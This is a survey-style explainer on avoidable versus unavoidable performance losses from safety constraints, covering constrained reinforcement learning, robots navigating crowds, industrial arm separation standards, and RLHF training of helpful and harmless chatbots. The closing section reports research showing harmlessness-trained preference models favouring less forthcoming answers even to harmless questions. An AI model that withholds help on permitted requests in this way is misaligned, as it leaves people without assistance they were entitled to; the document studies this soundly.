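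The result assumes a finite set of states and actions, which a robot with cameras and continuous joints doesn't have. It also assumes access to the simulator, and it applies only to the policy the agent finally adopts. Even the strict guarantee covers only the average safety score, with high probability, so individual episodes may still be unsafe.

Later work drops some of these assumptions. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the agent has no simulator that it can start from any state, and must learn from whole episodes of H steps. Up to constants and logarithms, the relaxed case again needs no more data than unconstrained learning, and the strict case needs (H/ζ)² times as much. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the analysis to several constraints. The room is then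 the largest margin by which a single policy can meet every constraint, so adding a constraint can reduce the room but never increase it.

The strict bound grows without limit as the room approaches zero. A rule that permits no unsafe events leaves no room, because no policy can do better than perfect safety.

### Staying safe during learning

An agent in a simulator can cause any number of accidents before anyone uses its final policy, but an agent that learns by running a real power grid must not cause a single blackout. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) studied this harder requirement, under which every step must be safe from the first episode onwards.

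They measure the price as *regret*, the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with the best safe policy. Over K episodes of H steps, provided K is large enough, they proved that the regret of any safe algorithm is at least the larger of two quantities:

dH√K / (16√2) and H / (24 Δ²)

Here d is the number of features that describe how the world responds to actions. Δ is now the agent's initial safety margin, which is the gap between the permitted danger level and the highest danger level of a policy already known to be safe, minus an allowance for how much the danger can vary between possible outcomes of one action.

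The first quantity grows with the number of episodes and has no safety term. The second is the reward lost to safety, and it stays the same however long the agent continues. If episodes last 20 steps with at most one point per step, this loss is 83 points when Δ is 0.1, or about the maximum reward from four episodes. When Δ is 0.01, it is 8,333 points, or the maximum reward from more than 400 episodes. Spread over a million episodes, even that would be less than a hundredth of a point per episode, but a small Δ is a serious handicap for an agent that can practise for only a few thousand episodes.

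Prior knowledge affects this performance loss more than the choice of algorithm does. Shi and colleagues assume that the agent starts with one policy that it knows to be safe, and that it knows that policy's danger level at each step. Without such a policy, the agent can't avoid unsafe actions in its first episode, so the requirement is impossible to meet. The known policy needn't collect much reward, and for some robots standing still would be enough. But a safer starting policy helps more than a barely safe one, since doubling Δ divides the second quantity by four.

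They also assume that the agent knows which states can follow each action, though not how likely each one is. An agent without this knowledge might avoid the best action forever to prevent an accident that could never happen, and its losses would grow in proportion to the number of episodes. If it overlooked a possible accident, it would eventually have one.

With these two kinds of knowledge, and some assumptions about how smoothly rewards and outcomes vary across actions, Shi and colleagues' algorithm stays safe at every step with high probability. The upper bound on its regret is proportional to 1/Δ and to the square root of the number of episodes. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about H²√d, so some of the regret it permits may be avoidable.

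### Learning where the limit lies

All these proofs assume that the agent knows the limit. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that also has to infer the limit, such as a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads in bad weather. The algorithm estimates the limit from experience and can then shift the estimate to be pessimistic, assuming the strictest limit consistent with the agent's data, or optimistic, assuming the loosest.

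For both versions, Zuo and He proved that the lost reward and the violations grow no faster than about √T over T episodes. The pessimistic version has a weaker guarantee on lost reward, with one term larger by a factor of √(SA), or 20 for a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, if the agent uses all its past data and everything else is equal. The optimistic version has an extra term in its guarantee on violations. An agent can also use a setting between the two.

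Zuo and He call this a fundamental trade-off between safety and performance, but they prove only upper bounds on how badly this particular algorithm can do. A better algorithm, or a sharper analysis of the same one, might narrow the difference. Their pessimistic agent isn't strictly safe either, since its guarantee still allows violations to accumulate during learning. Some of the performance loss also disappears if someone supplies the missing information. For example, a car with the correct speed limits in its map doesn't need to leave a margin for error in guessing them.

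## Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot that moves among people has to leave a margin for error about where they will walk next. If this margin uses up all the free space, the robot's planner finds every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot* and considered the loss of performance avoidable, because a usable path typically exists.

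A conventional planner predicts each pedestrian separately. It estimates the person's position and velocity, projects their movement forward, and draws a region around each predicted position to allow for error. The region grows with time. If the velocity estimate may be off by 0.3 metres per second in any direction, the region is 0.6 metres across after one second and 3 metres across after five. In a busy room the regions soon merge, and every path to the goal runs through one of them.

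### Why perfect prediction would not help

Many researchers tried to solve the problem with better predictions. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), argued that this can't work in general. The planner looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest expected penalty:

J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df

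Here f_1 to f_n are the paths of the n people, z is everything the sensors have recorded so far, and p is the probability of the people's paths given z. The penalty c is the length of the robot's path plus a term for collisions.

If the planner knew exactly where everyone was going to walk, the integral would reduce to c for those known paths. Each additional person would add another path across the same floor, which can block routes for the robot but never open one. In a fixed area, the lowest achievable penalty therefore rises as the crowd grows. Uncertainty widens each path into a band, which raises the penalty further. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour.

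Because p does not depend on f_R, the planner makes the same forecast whatever the robot does. The forecast therefore can't include a gap that will open as the robot approaches. Pedestrians often make such gaps. In video from a university doorway in Zurich, Trautman found people walking abreast who moved apart to let someone through from the other direction. Forecasting each person separately, however exactly, doesn't capture how people respond to the robot.

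### The interacting Gaussian process model

A planner could account for people's responses by assuming that everyone gives way to the robot. Trautman rejected this because the planner would then act as if the robot controlled the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Trautman instead treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicted all the paths together.

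The model starts with a separate Gaussian process for each person and for the robot. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole smooth paths, which the planner updates with each new position it observes. The robot's destination enters as if it were a measurement of its final position. The model then multiplies the separate forecasts by a term ψ that penalises closeness:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(f_R | z_R) × p(f_1 | z_1) × … × p(f_n | z_n)

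ψ = the product, over every pair i, j and every time step τ, of 1 − α exp(−|f_i(τ) − f_j(τ)|² / 2h²)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The pairs include the robot. When two agents are far apart, their factor is close to 1 and changes nothing. When they are in the same place, it drops to 1 − α. Trautman set α between 0.9 and 0.99, and set h to the closest distance at which pedestrians passed each other. (The thesis omits the square in the formula but includes it in the accompanying graph.)

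The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, and the robot takes the first step of its own path. The planner then repeats the calculation with new observations, about ten times a second.

In an invented example, a robot and a person approach each other head-on in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to the middle, with probability 0.6, or move 0.4 metres to its own right, with probability 0.4. The walls leave no room to move further, and the robot may pass only if their centres are at least 0.8 metres apart. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.4 metres, the moment of passing looks like this:

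| Robot | Person | Distance | Separate forecasts | Closeness factor | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle | 0 m | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Aside | Middle | 0.4 m | 0.24 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Middle | Aside | 0.4 m | 0.24 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Aside | Aside | 0.8 m | 0.16 | 0.87 | 41% |

A planner that models the person separately from the robot predicts that the person will keep to the middle. The robot can then put at most 0.4 metres between them by moving aside, so it stops. A planner that models the two jointly predicts that both will most probably move aside, so the robot starts moving to its right.

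If the person keeps to the middle anyway, the observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation. Once the separate forecast puts the person's chance of staying there at 95 per cent, the combination in which only the robot moves aside has a joint probability of 81 per cent. The predicted distance is then 0.4 metres, so the robot has to stop after all.

In a real corridor, both could dodge left just as well, so the joint distribution has more than one peak. Trautman approximated this distribution by drawing random sets of paths from the separate forecasts and weighting each set by ψ. This becomes impractical in large crowds. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) estimates that covering the possibilities takes around 2^(2nT) samples for n agents and T time steps, or about 10^30 for five agents and ten steps.

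### The cafeteria trials

Trautman tested the model at lunchtime in a Caltech dining hall. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through whatever crowd was there, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Three stereo cameras in the ceiling tracked the patrons, and the planner considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Trautman followed the robot and pressed an emergency stop if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. Every run that ended this way counted as unsafe.

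The trials consisted of 488 runs. The basic cooperative planner used the model above with one destination per person. An extended version allowed several destinations per person, such as the pizza bar and the soda fountain. The non-cooperative planner used the extended version's forecasts of individuals but assumed that nobody would react to the robot.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
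|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, basic | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, extended | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The non-cooperative planner happened to face dense crowds more often, so the last column adjusts for crowd density. It applies each planner's rate of unsafe runs at each density to the non-cooperative planner's mix of densities. After this adjustment, the extended planner is about twice as safe as the non-cooperative one, whereas Trautman reported a threefold difference. Some of the rates used come from fewer than ten runs.

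The basic planner's result supports the argument about perfect prediction. The basic planner forecast individuals' movements less accurately than the non-cooperative planner but had fewer unsafe runs. The non-cooperative planner didn't account for people making way, so it often sent the robot creeping along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls.

A fourth planner gave the clearest example of freezing. It kept the robot on a straight line and chose the highest speed with an acceptable risk of collision. In 80 runs, the robot never got through a crowd with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre, because it barely moved until the crowd had thinned out.

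Six people also drove the robot by remote control in 85 runs. At most densities, the extended planner's completed runs took only slightly longer than theirs. Most of the fourth planner's delay was therefore avoidable with the same robot and cameras. The non-cooperative planner's completed runs were also reasonably quick, but it mostly finished when the crowd happened to leave an opening.

Above about 0.8 people per square metre, where patrons stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, none of the planners worked reliably. All five of the extended planner's runs in the densest crowds were unsafe. The thesis describes this planner as comparable to human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre, but *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal article on the same trials, lowers the figure to 0.8. The drivers found such crowds extremely difficult but got through, which suggests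 that the planner's failures there were partly avoidable. However, the drivers could see more than the ceiling cameras recorded, and their safety record isn't strictly comparable because their runs had no emergency stops by definition.

Trautman designed the planners, decided when to press the stop button, and walked within a few metres of the robot in every run. Patrons may have made way for Trautman as well as for the robot.

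### Freezing and collisions in later systems

In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017), Vemula, Muelling and Oh criticised the closeness term because Trautman had designed it by hand, and a simple repulsion may not match how people move around each other. They instead used recordings of pedestrians to learn how a person's velocity depends on the positions of their neighbours.

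*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) examines how far a robot can get without people's cooperation and defines freezing geometrically. A robot that must keep a clearance Ω from everyone freezes when the people standing in front of it are all within Ω and less than 2Ω apart. With a clearance of 0.5 metres, it can't pass between two people who stand 0.9 metres apart. If nobody moves, no software can get the robot through that gap without reducing the clearance. Industrial robot arms have to keep a similar separation distance from workers.

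However, the robot can avoid getting into that position. The Frozone planner picks out the pedestrians who are walking towards the robot's path, predicts where they will be shortly, and turns the robot by the smallest angle that keeps it outside the area around those places. In difficult test scenarios, this reduced freezing by more than 80 per cent compared with earlier methods, which means much of the freezing was avoidable even without people's help. But Sathyamoorthy and colleagues designed Frozone only for crowds of up to 1 person per square metre, and they write that above a certain density, freezing is hard to avoid completely unless people cooperate.

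Recent learned planners rarely freeze, so their failures are mostly collisions. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a robot in a simulated 3-by-3-metre square with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21. The robot was frozen less than 1 per cent of the time. It reached its goal without touching anyone in 96 per cent of runs with 11 pedestrians and 86 per cent with 21. For ORCA, a standard method in which all agents share the work of avoiding each other, this success rate fell from 95 to 75 per cent and freezing increased, even though ORCA had exact data on everyone's position and speed.

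Part of the improvement came from a change to the training reward. Zhang and colleagues penalized the robot for coming close to people, but reduced the penalty in denser crowds so that it wouldn't outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. With 21 pedestrians, the success rate was 86 per cent with the reduced penalty and 80 per cent with a fixed one. Results with the fixed penalty varied a lot between training runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

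An experiment in *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much these planners depend on people making way. The *HiCrowd* planner has the robot join a group walking in a suitable direction. It was tested alongside four other planners in 500 simulated episodes based on recordings of real pedestrians. In one version the simulated people reacted to the robot, while in the other they repeated their recorded movements exactly, whatever the robot did.

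| Planner | Collisions, people react | Out of time, people react | Collisions, people don't react | Out of time, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| HiCrowd without group-following | 0% | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 0% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| ORCA | 0% | 23% | 26% | 13% |
| SARL (learned) | 0% | 22% | 71% | 5% |

No planner caused a collision when people reacted to the robot, so a test with only cooperative pedestrians would have made all five planners look equally safe. When people didn't react, CrowdAttn collided in 44 per cent of episodes and SARL in 71 per cent. Real crowds probably fall between these extremes, since most people step aside for a robot they have noticed.

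The first two rows isolate the effect of following a group, because both planners use the same short-range controller. When people didn't react to the robot, group-following reduced the average travel time from 41 to 22 seconds and the time spent standing still from 5.6 to 0.1 per cent. The collision rate was 3 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance. Most of the delay was therefore avoidable at roughly equal safety without people stepping aside. Zhu and colleagues also ran the robot 20 times through a crowded museum without collisions or freezing, though a supervisor walked with it, holding its handle.

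Freezing isn't even reliably safe. *TASC* (2026) presents a learned planner that rarely runs out of time but, with ten simulated pedestrians, has a collision in about one episode in six. In most of these collisions, a pedestrian walks into the robot. Adding a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision was less than 2 seconds away raised the collision rate to 30.9 per cent, because pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. With the rule, 14 per cent of episodes also ran out of time. The rule made both safety and performance worse, at least with simulated pedestrians who yield only weakly.

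### The cost to bystanders

When a robot gets through a crowd because people step aside, those people bear some of the delay and effort. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in stations and similar spaces, reviews earlier research in which bystanders repeatedly did "accommodation work", such as clearing a space for a robot or adapting to its movement. Trautman's results include the robot's travel time but not the time patrons lost.

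People also make way for each other, and Trautman's model gives the robot no priority over them. But a planner's success rate doesn't show whether a delivery robot deserves the same courtesy as a person, because that depends on whose time should count.

Researchers measure the burden on pedestrians in several ways. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues measure the distance the robot keeps from people, and give the robot the best possible score when it passes behind someone, because this leaves the space in front of that person free. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) simulates the same crowd with and without the robot and compares each pedestrian's two paths using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that could join two walkers if each followed one of the paths from start to finish without turning back.

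*PopNavShift* (2026) measures lost time. For each simulated pedestrian j, the delay is

ΔT_j = T_j (with the robot) − T_j (without the robot)

It reports both the average delay to pedestrians and the average for the worst-affected tenth. Suppose a robot saves 10 seconds by cutting through a group of twenty people, and two of them have to wait 4 seconds each. The average delay is 0.4 seconds, but 4 seconds for the worst-affected tenth. The planner has recovered 10 seconds of avoidable loss if only the robot's time counts, but 2 seconds if everyone's time counts equally. If the owner required the robot to delay nobody, it could not take this shortcut, and the 10-second loss would be unavoidable unless the robot could find another way through.

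## Robot arms working beside people

Unlike a robot in a crowd, a factory arm is not allowed to count on people to step aside. Its safety rules assume that a worker might walk straight towards it without noticing, so the arm has to stop in time by itself. How much work it loses depends largely on how early it slows down.

### From fences to speed and separation monitoring

Factories traditionally kept robots in fenced cells and stopped them whenever someone came in. Laser scanners later let factories slow or stop only the robots near the person, as *Modular Lidar System for Multiple Field-of-View Ranging* recounts. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common layout that divides the floor around the arm into three zones. The arm runs at full speed while everyone is in the outer zone, slows down when someone enters the middle one, and stops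 when someone enters the inner one.

This is a simple form of *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the arm slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch it. A finer version continuously recalculates the permitted speed from the measured distance between the arm and the person. The main alternative, *power and force limiting*, permits contact but limits how hard the arm may hit or squeeze someone.

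The international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition listed both approaches but didn't explain how to implement them. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the details in 2016, including a formula for the distance an arm must keep from people. The 2025 edition moved the distance formulas into Annex L of its second part, which covers robot installation. The annex is normative, meaning it is binding.

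### The protective separation distance

The formula in ISO/TS 15066, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* prints it, is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the smallest permitted distance between the person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The first three terms cover movement before the arm stops, and the other three allow for imperfect sensing.

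An example shows how large the terms are. An arm needs 0.15 seconds to react (T_r) and then brakes at a constant 2.5 metres per second squared (a), and the three sensing terms together add 0.25 metres. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a real arm that used these three values. The person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second (v_h), the specification's default when nobody measures the person's speed. The two robot speeds (v_r), 2 and 0.5 metres per second, are invented. Braking from them takes v_r/a, or 0.8 and 0.2 seconds.

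| Term | What it covers | Arm at 2 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h = v_h (T_r + v_r/a) | The person's walking until the arm has stopped | 1.52 m | 0.56 m |
| S_r = v_r T_r | The arm's travel before it starts to brake | 0.30 m | 0.08 m |
| S_s = v_r² / 2a | The arm's travel while braking | 0.80 m | 0.05 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Reach into the sensed area before detection, and errors in locating the person and the robot | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
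| S_p | Total | 2.87 m | 0.94 m |

The person's walking makes up more than half of the full-speed distance. When the whole distance is sorted by cause, braking accounts for 2.08 metres, reaction time for 0.54 and sensing for 0.25.

A fixed stop zone has to be 2.87 metres deep because the arm might be moving at full speed when somebody enters. When the arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second, 0.94 metres would be enough. The other 1.93 metres, two thirds of the zone, come from assuming full speed at all times. The 0.94 metres consist of 0.32 for reaction time, 0.37 for braking and 0.25 for sensing.

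Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives the fastest it may approach a person at distance d, where E is the 0.25-metre sensing allowance:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(d − E)) − a T_r − v_h

| Distance to the person | Speed with a fixed stop zone | Speed with continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 1.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 1.02 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0.56 m/s |
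| 0.49 m | 0 | 0 |

If somebody works 2 metres from the arm all day, the fixed zone stops it completely, whereas continuous monitoring lets it run at 70 per cent of full speed. Both rules leave the arm enough room to stop if the person starts walking towards it at any moment. So at this distance at least 70 per cent of the lost speed is avoidable with the same arm and the same sensing error, provided the sensor measures how far away the person is and not just whether they have entered the zone.

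The arm could go faster still if a sensor measured the person's speed. If the person is standing still, the formula requires a distance of only 1.35 metres for the arm to move at full speed. But the person could start walking while the arm is braking, so the extra speed would make the arm somewhat less safe.

Other arms need very different distances. The arm in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reacted in 0.1 seconds and stopped in another 0.43, so the person's walking alone adds 0.85 metres. For the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 metres before adding the intrusion distance and the error in locating the person. The calculation uses an arm speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. An arm braking steadily from that speed would travel 25 centimetres in 0.1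 seconds, so the result is realistic only for an arm moving at about 1 metre per second.

### Resizing the zone in two factories

Many cells already in production have a fixed zone because engineers must test and approve every configuration. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) looked for a better fixed size in two working factory cells. A large zone lets the arm move fast, but people who are only passing by keep entering it, and each entry makes the arm stop and restart. Shrinking the zone reduces these interruptions, but the arm must then move more slowly unless it can brake harder.

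A camera recorded where people went over several shifts. Software separated those working at the cell from those passing through, and the researchers replayed the recorded paths against each possible zone. They then chose the zone with the lowest value of

c_s λ + c_p (1 − v / v_nom)

where λ is the rate of stops the zone would have caused, v the speed it permits and v_nom the arm's normal speed. The two weights, c_s and c_p, convert stops and slow running into lost production time.

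In one cell this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the separation requirement. Output rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells. Confidentiality agreements kept Bajrami and colleagues from publishing the full data, and with only two cells studied, the gain in another cell could be very different. But the result comes from real production under an unchanged safety rule, so it is good evidence that some of the loss was avoidable.

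The researchers couldn't recruit any other companies to try the system. Firms worried about data protection and did not want to change a safety arrangement that had already passed its tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers cite a survey of German robot installers in which only 32 per cent thought a data-based reassessment of a working cell was worthwhile. An avoidable performance loss can therefore persist because the firm expects removing it to take more money and effort than the improvement is worth.

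Larger time savings are possible when the controller adjusts the zone continuously. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller by Scalera and colleagues that reduced task time by up to 60.8 per cent compared with a fixed zone, and by up to 26.5 per cent compared with another continuously adjusted zone. Both figures are best cases with idealised sensing.

### The smallest correction that keeps the arm safe

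Ordinary speed monitoring keeps the arm on its planned path and changes only how fast it moves. If a person stands next to the path, the arm waits. A *control barrier function* filter can also let it move aside. The function, h, measures how much safety is left. It is positive while the arm is safe and zero at the limit. The filter requires

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

so the margin may shrink only in proportion to what remains of it. With γ = 10 per second, a margin of 20 centimetres may shrink at up to 2 metres per second, but a margin of 2 centimetres only at 0.2. The arm can thus move freely at a distance and has to approach the limit gently.

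Parma and colleagues define h as d_min − C, where C now stands for the whole 0.25-metre allowance. The controller predicts the smallest distance, d_min, that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop immediately and the person kept their present acceleration. Every 2 milliseconds it chooses the joint accelerations u that

minimise ‖ẍ − J̇q̇ − Ju‖² subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0 and the limits of the joints

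Here ẍ is the acceleration the task requires at the tip of the arm, q̇ contains the joint speeds, and the matrix J converts joint motion into motion of the tip. The expression being squared is the difference between that acceleration and the one the arm will produce. If the planned motion is already safe, the difference can be zero and the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraint for every monitored pair of points on the arm and the body.

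A second version also lets the arm slow down along its path and limits how far it can stray from that path. Parma and colleagues compared both versions with standard speed monitoring in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, using the same recorded human movements and pick-and-place task.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Mean speed, relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed monitoring | 41 | 100% | 15% |
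| Filter without a limit on straying | 994 | 63% | not applicable |
| Filter that can slow down and must stay near the path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

With the first filter, the arm completed the most laps but missed more than a third of the waypoints, and its detours took it into the worker's space. The second filter is more useful because an arm has to reach the place where it picks up a part. With this filter, the arm completed 19 times as many laps as with standard monitoring, although its mean speed was only about five times as high.

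The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable, because the controllers weren't equally safe. Standard monitoring assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, while the filters relied on a prediction of the person's actual movement. In a test with a live person, the second filter sometimes let the separation fall below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the allowance C, which would reduce the gain. They scored the controllers on laps, waypoints and speed, but not on how often each broke the distance limit.

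### Keeping a verified stop available

A *reachability-based shield* still assumes the worst case, but only for a fraction of a second. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) used one with a robot arm that learned by trial and error. The learning agent chose a new target position five times a second, and the shield checked the motion 250 times a second.

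Each check covers the next small step of the planned motion followed by a complete stop. The shield calculates the space the arm would sweep through and the space the person could reach in that time, assuming every part of the body can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, it carries out the stop that passed the previous check. The arm starts at rest and never takes a step without a verified stop to follow, so it can always stop before contact.

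With a robot arm, the region around each person grows only until the arm has stopped, rather than for several seconds as in the crowd example. Under Thumm and Althoff's settings, the arm takes a little over 0.2 seconds to stop from full speed, and a hand can move less than half a metre in that time.

They tested the shield in simulation with recordings of a person walking up to the table and using a wrench. When the arm had to reach random positions, the agents trained with and without the shield both succeeded in about 65 per cent of episodes. About 20 per cent of episodes without the shield ended in a dangerous collision. None did with the shield, though in about 10 per cent of those episodes the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. Most of the shielded agent's other failures happened because the person was blocking the target.

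A collision ended the episode and counted as a failure, so an unshielded arm that hit the person got no credit for anything it might have done afterwards. This is a sensible way to score a robot, but it lowers the unconstrained baseline, so the equal success rates do not quite mean that the safety constraint did not reduce performance.

In a second task, the person stood on the shortest route to the target. The unshielded agent never learned to go round them. It collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later. The shielded agent learned to go round, probably because its episodes lasted long enough for it to find the way. The constraint therefore improved measured performance on this task.

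### Allowing harmless contact

With any of these methods, an arm that must never touch anyone while it is moving has to stop if a person stays close. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, therefore let the shield permit contact if the arm is moving too slowly to injure anyone. Their SARA shield first checks whether the arm could trap a body part against a table or between two of its own links. A trapped hand can't move away with the blow, so the limit on the arm's kinetic energy is much lower. For a sharp-edged tool, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it couldn't. In one collision test, their arm had an effective moving mass of 4.3 kilograms. With that mass, it would have to slow to about 0.1 metres per second if the hand could be trapped and about 0.42 if it couldn't.

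Six people each did five tasks for three minutes in the arm's workspace, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the arm stood still. Thumm and colleagues then simulated how far the arm would have got along its programmed path under each safety method. The arm's progress without any safety method counts as 100 per cent.

| Method | Contact with the moving arm | Share of motion completed |
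|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | Never | 6.8% |
| Constant limit of 0.25 m/s | At low speed | 38.5% |
| Shield that prevents contact | Never | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, always using the limits for trapping | If harmless | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | If harmless | 92.6% |

We can split this loss as in the warehouse example. The fixed zone loses 93.2 points. The contact-preventing shield recovers 52.4 of them, more than half, under the same requirement and the same assumptions about the person. Permitting harmless contact recovers another 33.4, leaving 7.4. A better shield might recover more at either step, so at least 52.4 points of the loss are avoidable without any contact, and at most 7.4 are unavoidable once harmless contact is allowed.

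The 33.4 points count as avoidable only if the owner accepts harmless contact. ISO 10218 allows contact within limits on force, pressure or energy, and SARA shield stayed within those limits in collision tests. But *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* notes that protecting workers can include preventing psychological harm from threatening movements.

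The fixed zone performed badly partly because the tasks kept people within arm's reach nearly all the time. It would reduce performance far less in a cell that people only occasionally walk past, which helps explain why Bajrami and colleagues gained only 9 per cent. The recorded people also couldn't react to a moving arm, but the results were similar when Thumm and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real arm and a person working beside it, at 55.9 per cent for the contact-preventing shield and 93.7 per cent for SARA shield.

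### Brakes, sensors and fast hands

Software can decide when the arm brakes but can't raise its maximum braking rate. In the worked example, doubling that rate would shorten the full-speed distance from 2.87 to 1.83 metres. Halving the reaction time would shorten it by 0.27 metres, and perfect sensing by 0.25. Better hardware could achieve some of these reductions, but Bajrami and colleagues point out that a heavily loaded arm can't brake much harder without straining its drives, the fixture or the workpiece.

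A shield's guarantees also depend on its assumptions about sensors and people. SARA shield needs a known upper limit on the error and delay in measuring the person's position, and the researchers used a motion-tracking system to meet this requirement. A cheaper camera with larger errors would force the arm to slow down earlier. Both shields take the person's top speed from ISO 13855, but the 2022 shield uses 2 metres per second and SARA shield uses 1.6. In the worked example, the higher figure would add 0.38 metres to the full-speed distance. The lower figure allows the arm to work closer to people, but the guarantee no longer covers a hand that moves faster than 1.6 metres per second.

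## Training chatbots to be helpful and harmless

Developers rely on people's judgements of how helpful or harmful a chatbot's answers are, because no sensor can measure this the way a robot arm's controller can measure the distance to a worker. A chatbot can therefore lose helpfulness if its raters reward safe answers that are less helpful than they could be, a problem that doesn't arise with robot arms.

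The standard way to use these judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, a *preference model* (also called a reward model) learns to give every answer a score r, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point more than B, for example, raters should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The chatbot then writes answers to a large set of prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn higher scores. A small penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

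### Two sets of preferences

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did much of the early work on this problem. In 2021 Askell and colleagues defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and they expected these goals to conflict whenever someone asks for help with a harmful act. They asked people using their chat interface to choose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn.

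Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a similar interface to collect two sets of preferences. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for advice or help with a task and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* answer, and the researchers treated the other as better in training. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, nearly all with 52-billion-parameter models.

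A preference model trained on only one set did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found the same pattern on other tests after training 54 small preference models on these data. On one test of ordinary helpfulness, the models trained only for helpfulness picked the better of two answers 96 per cent of the time, while those trained only for harmlessness did so 16 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The models trained only for harmlessness had probably learned to prefer the less forthcoming answer, even to harmless questions.

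Even so, one model can learn from both sets. Bai and colleagues varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 per cent, always with 42,000 comparisons. Larger models did better on both goals at once, and their performance depended less on the exact mixture. In another experiment, they gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. This experiment didn't hold harmlessness equal across models, but every model had the same data and weighting, so the difference must come from model size.

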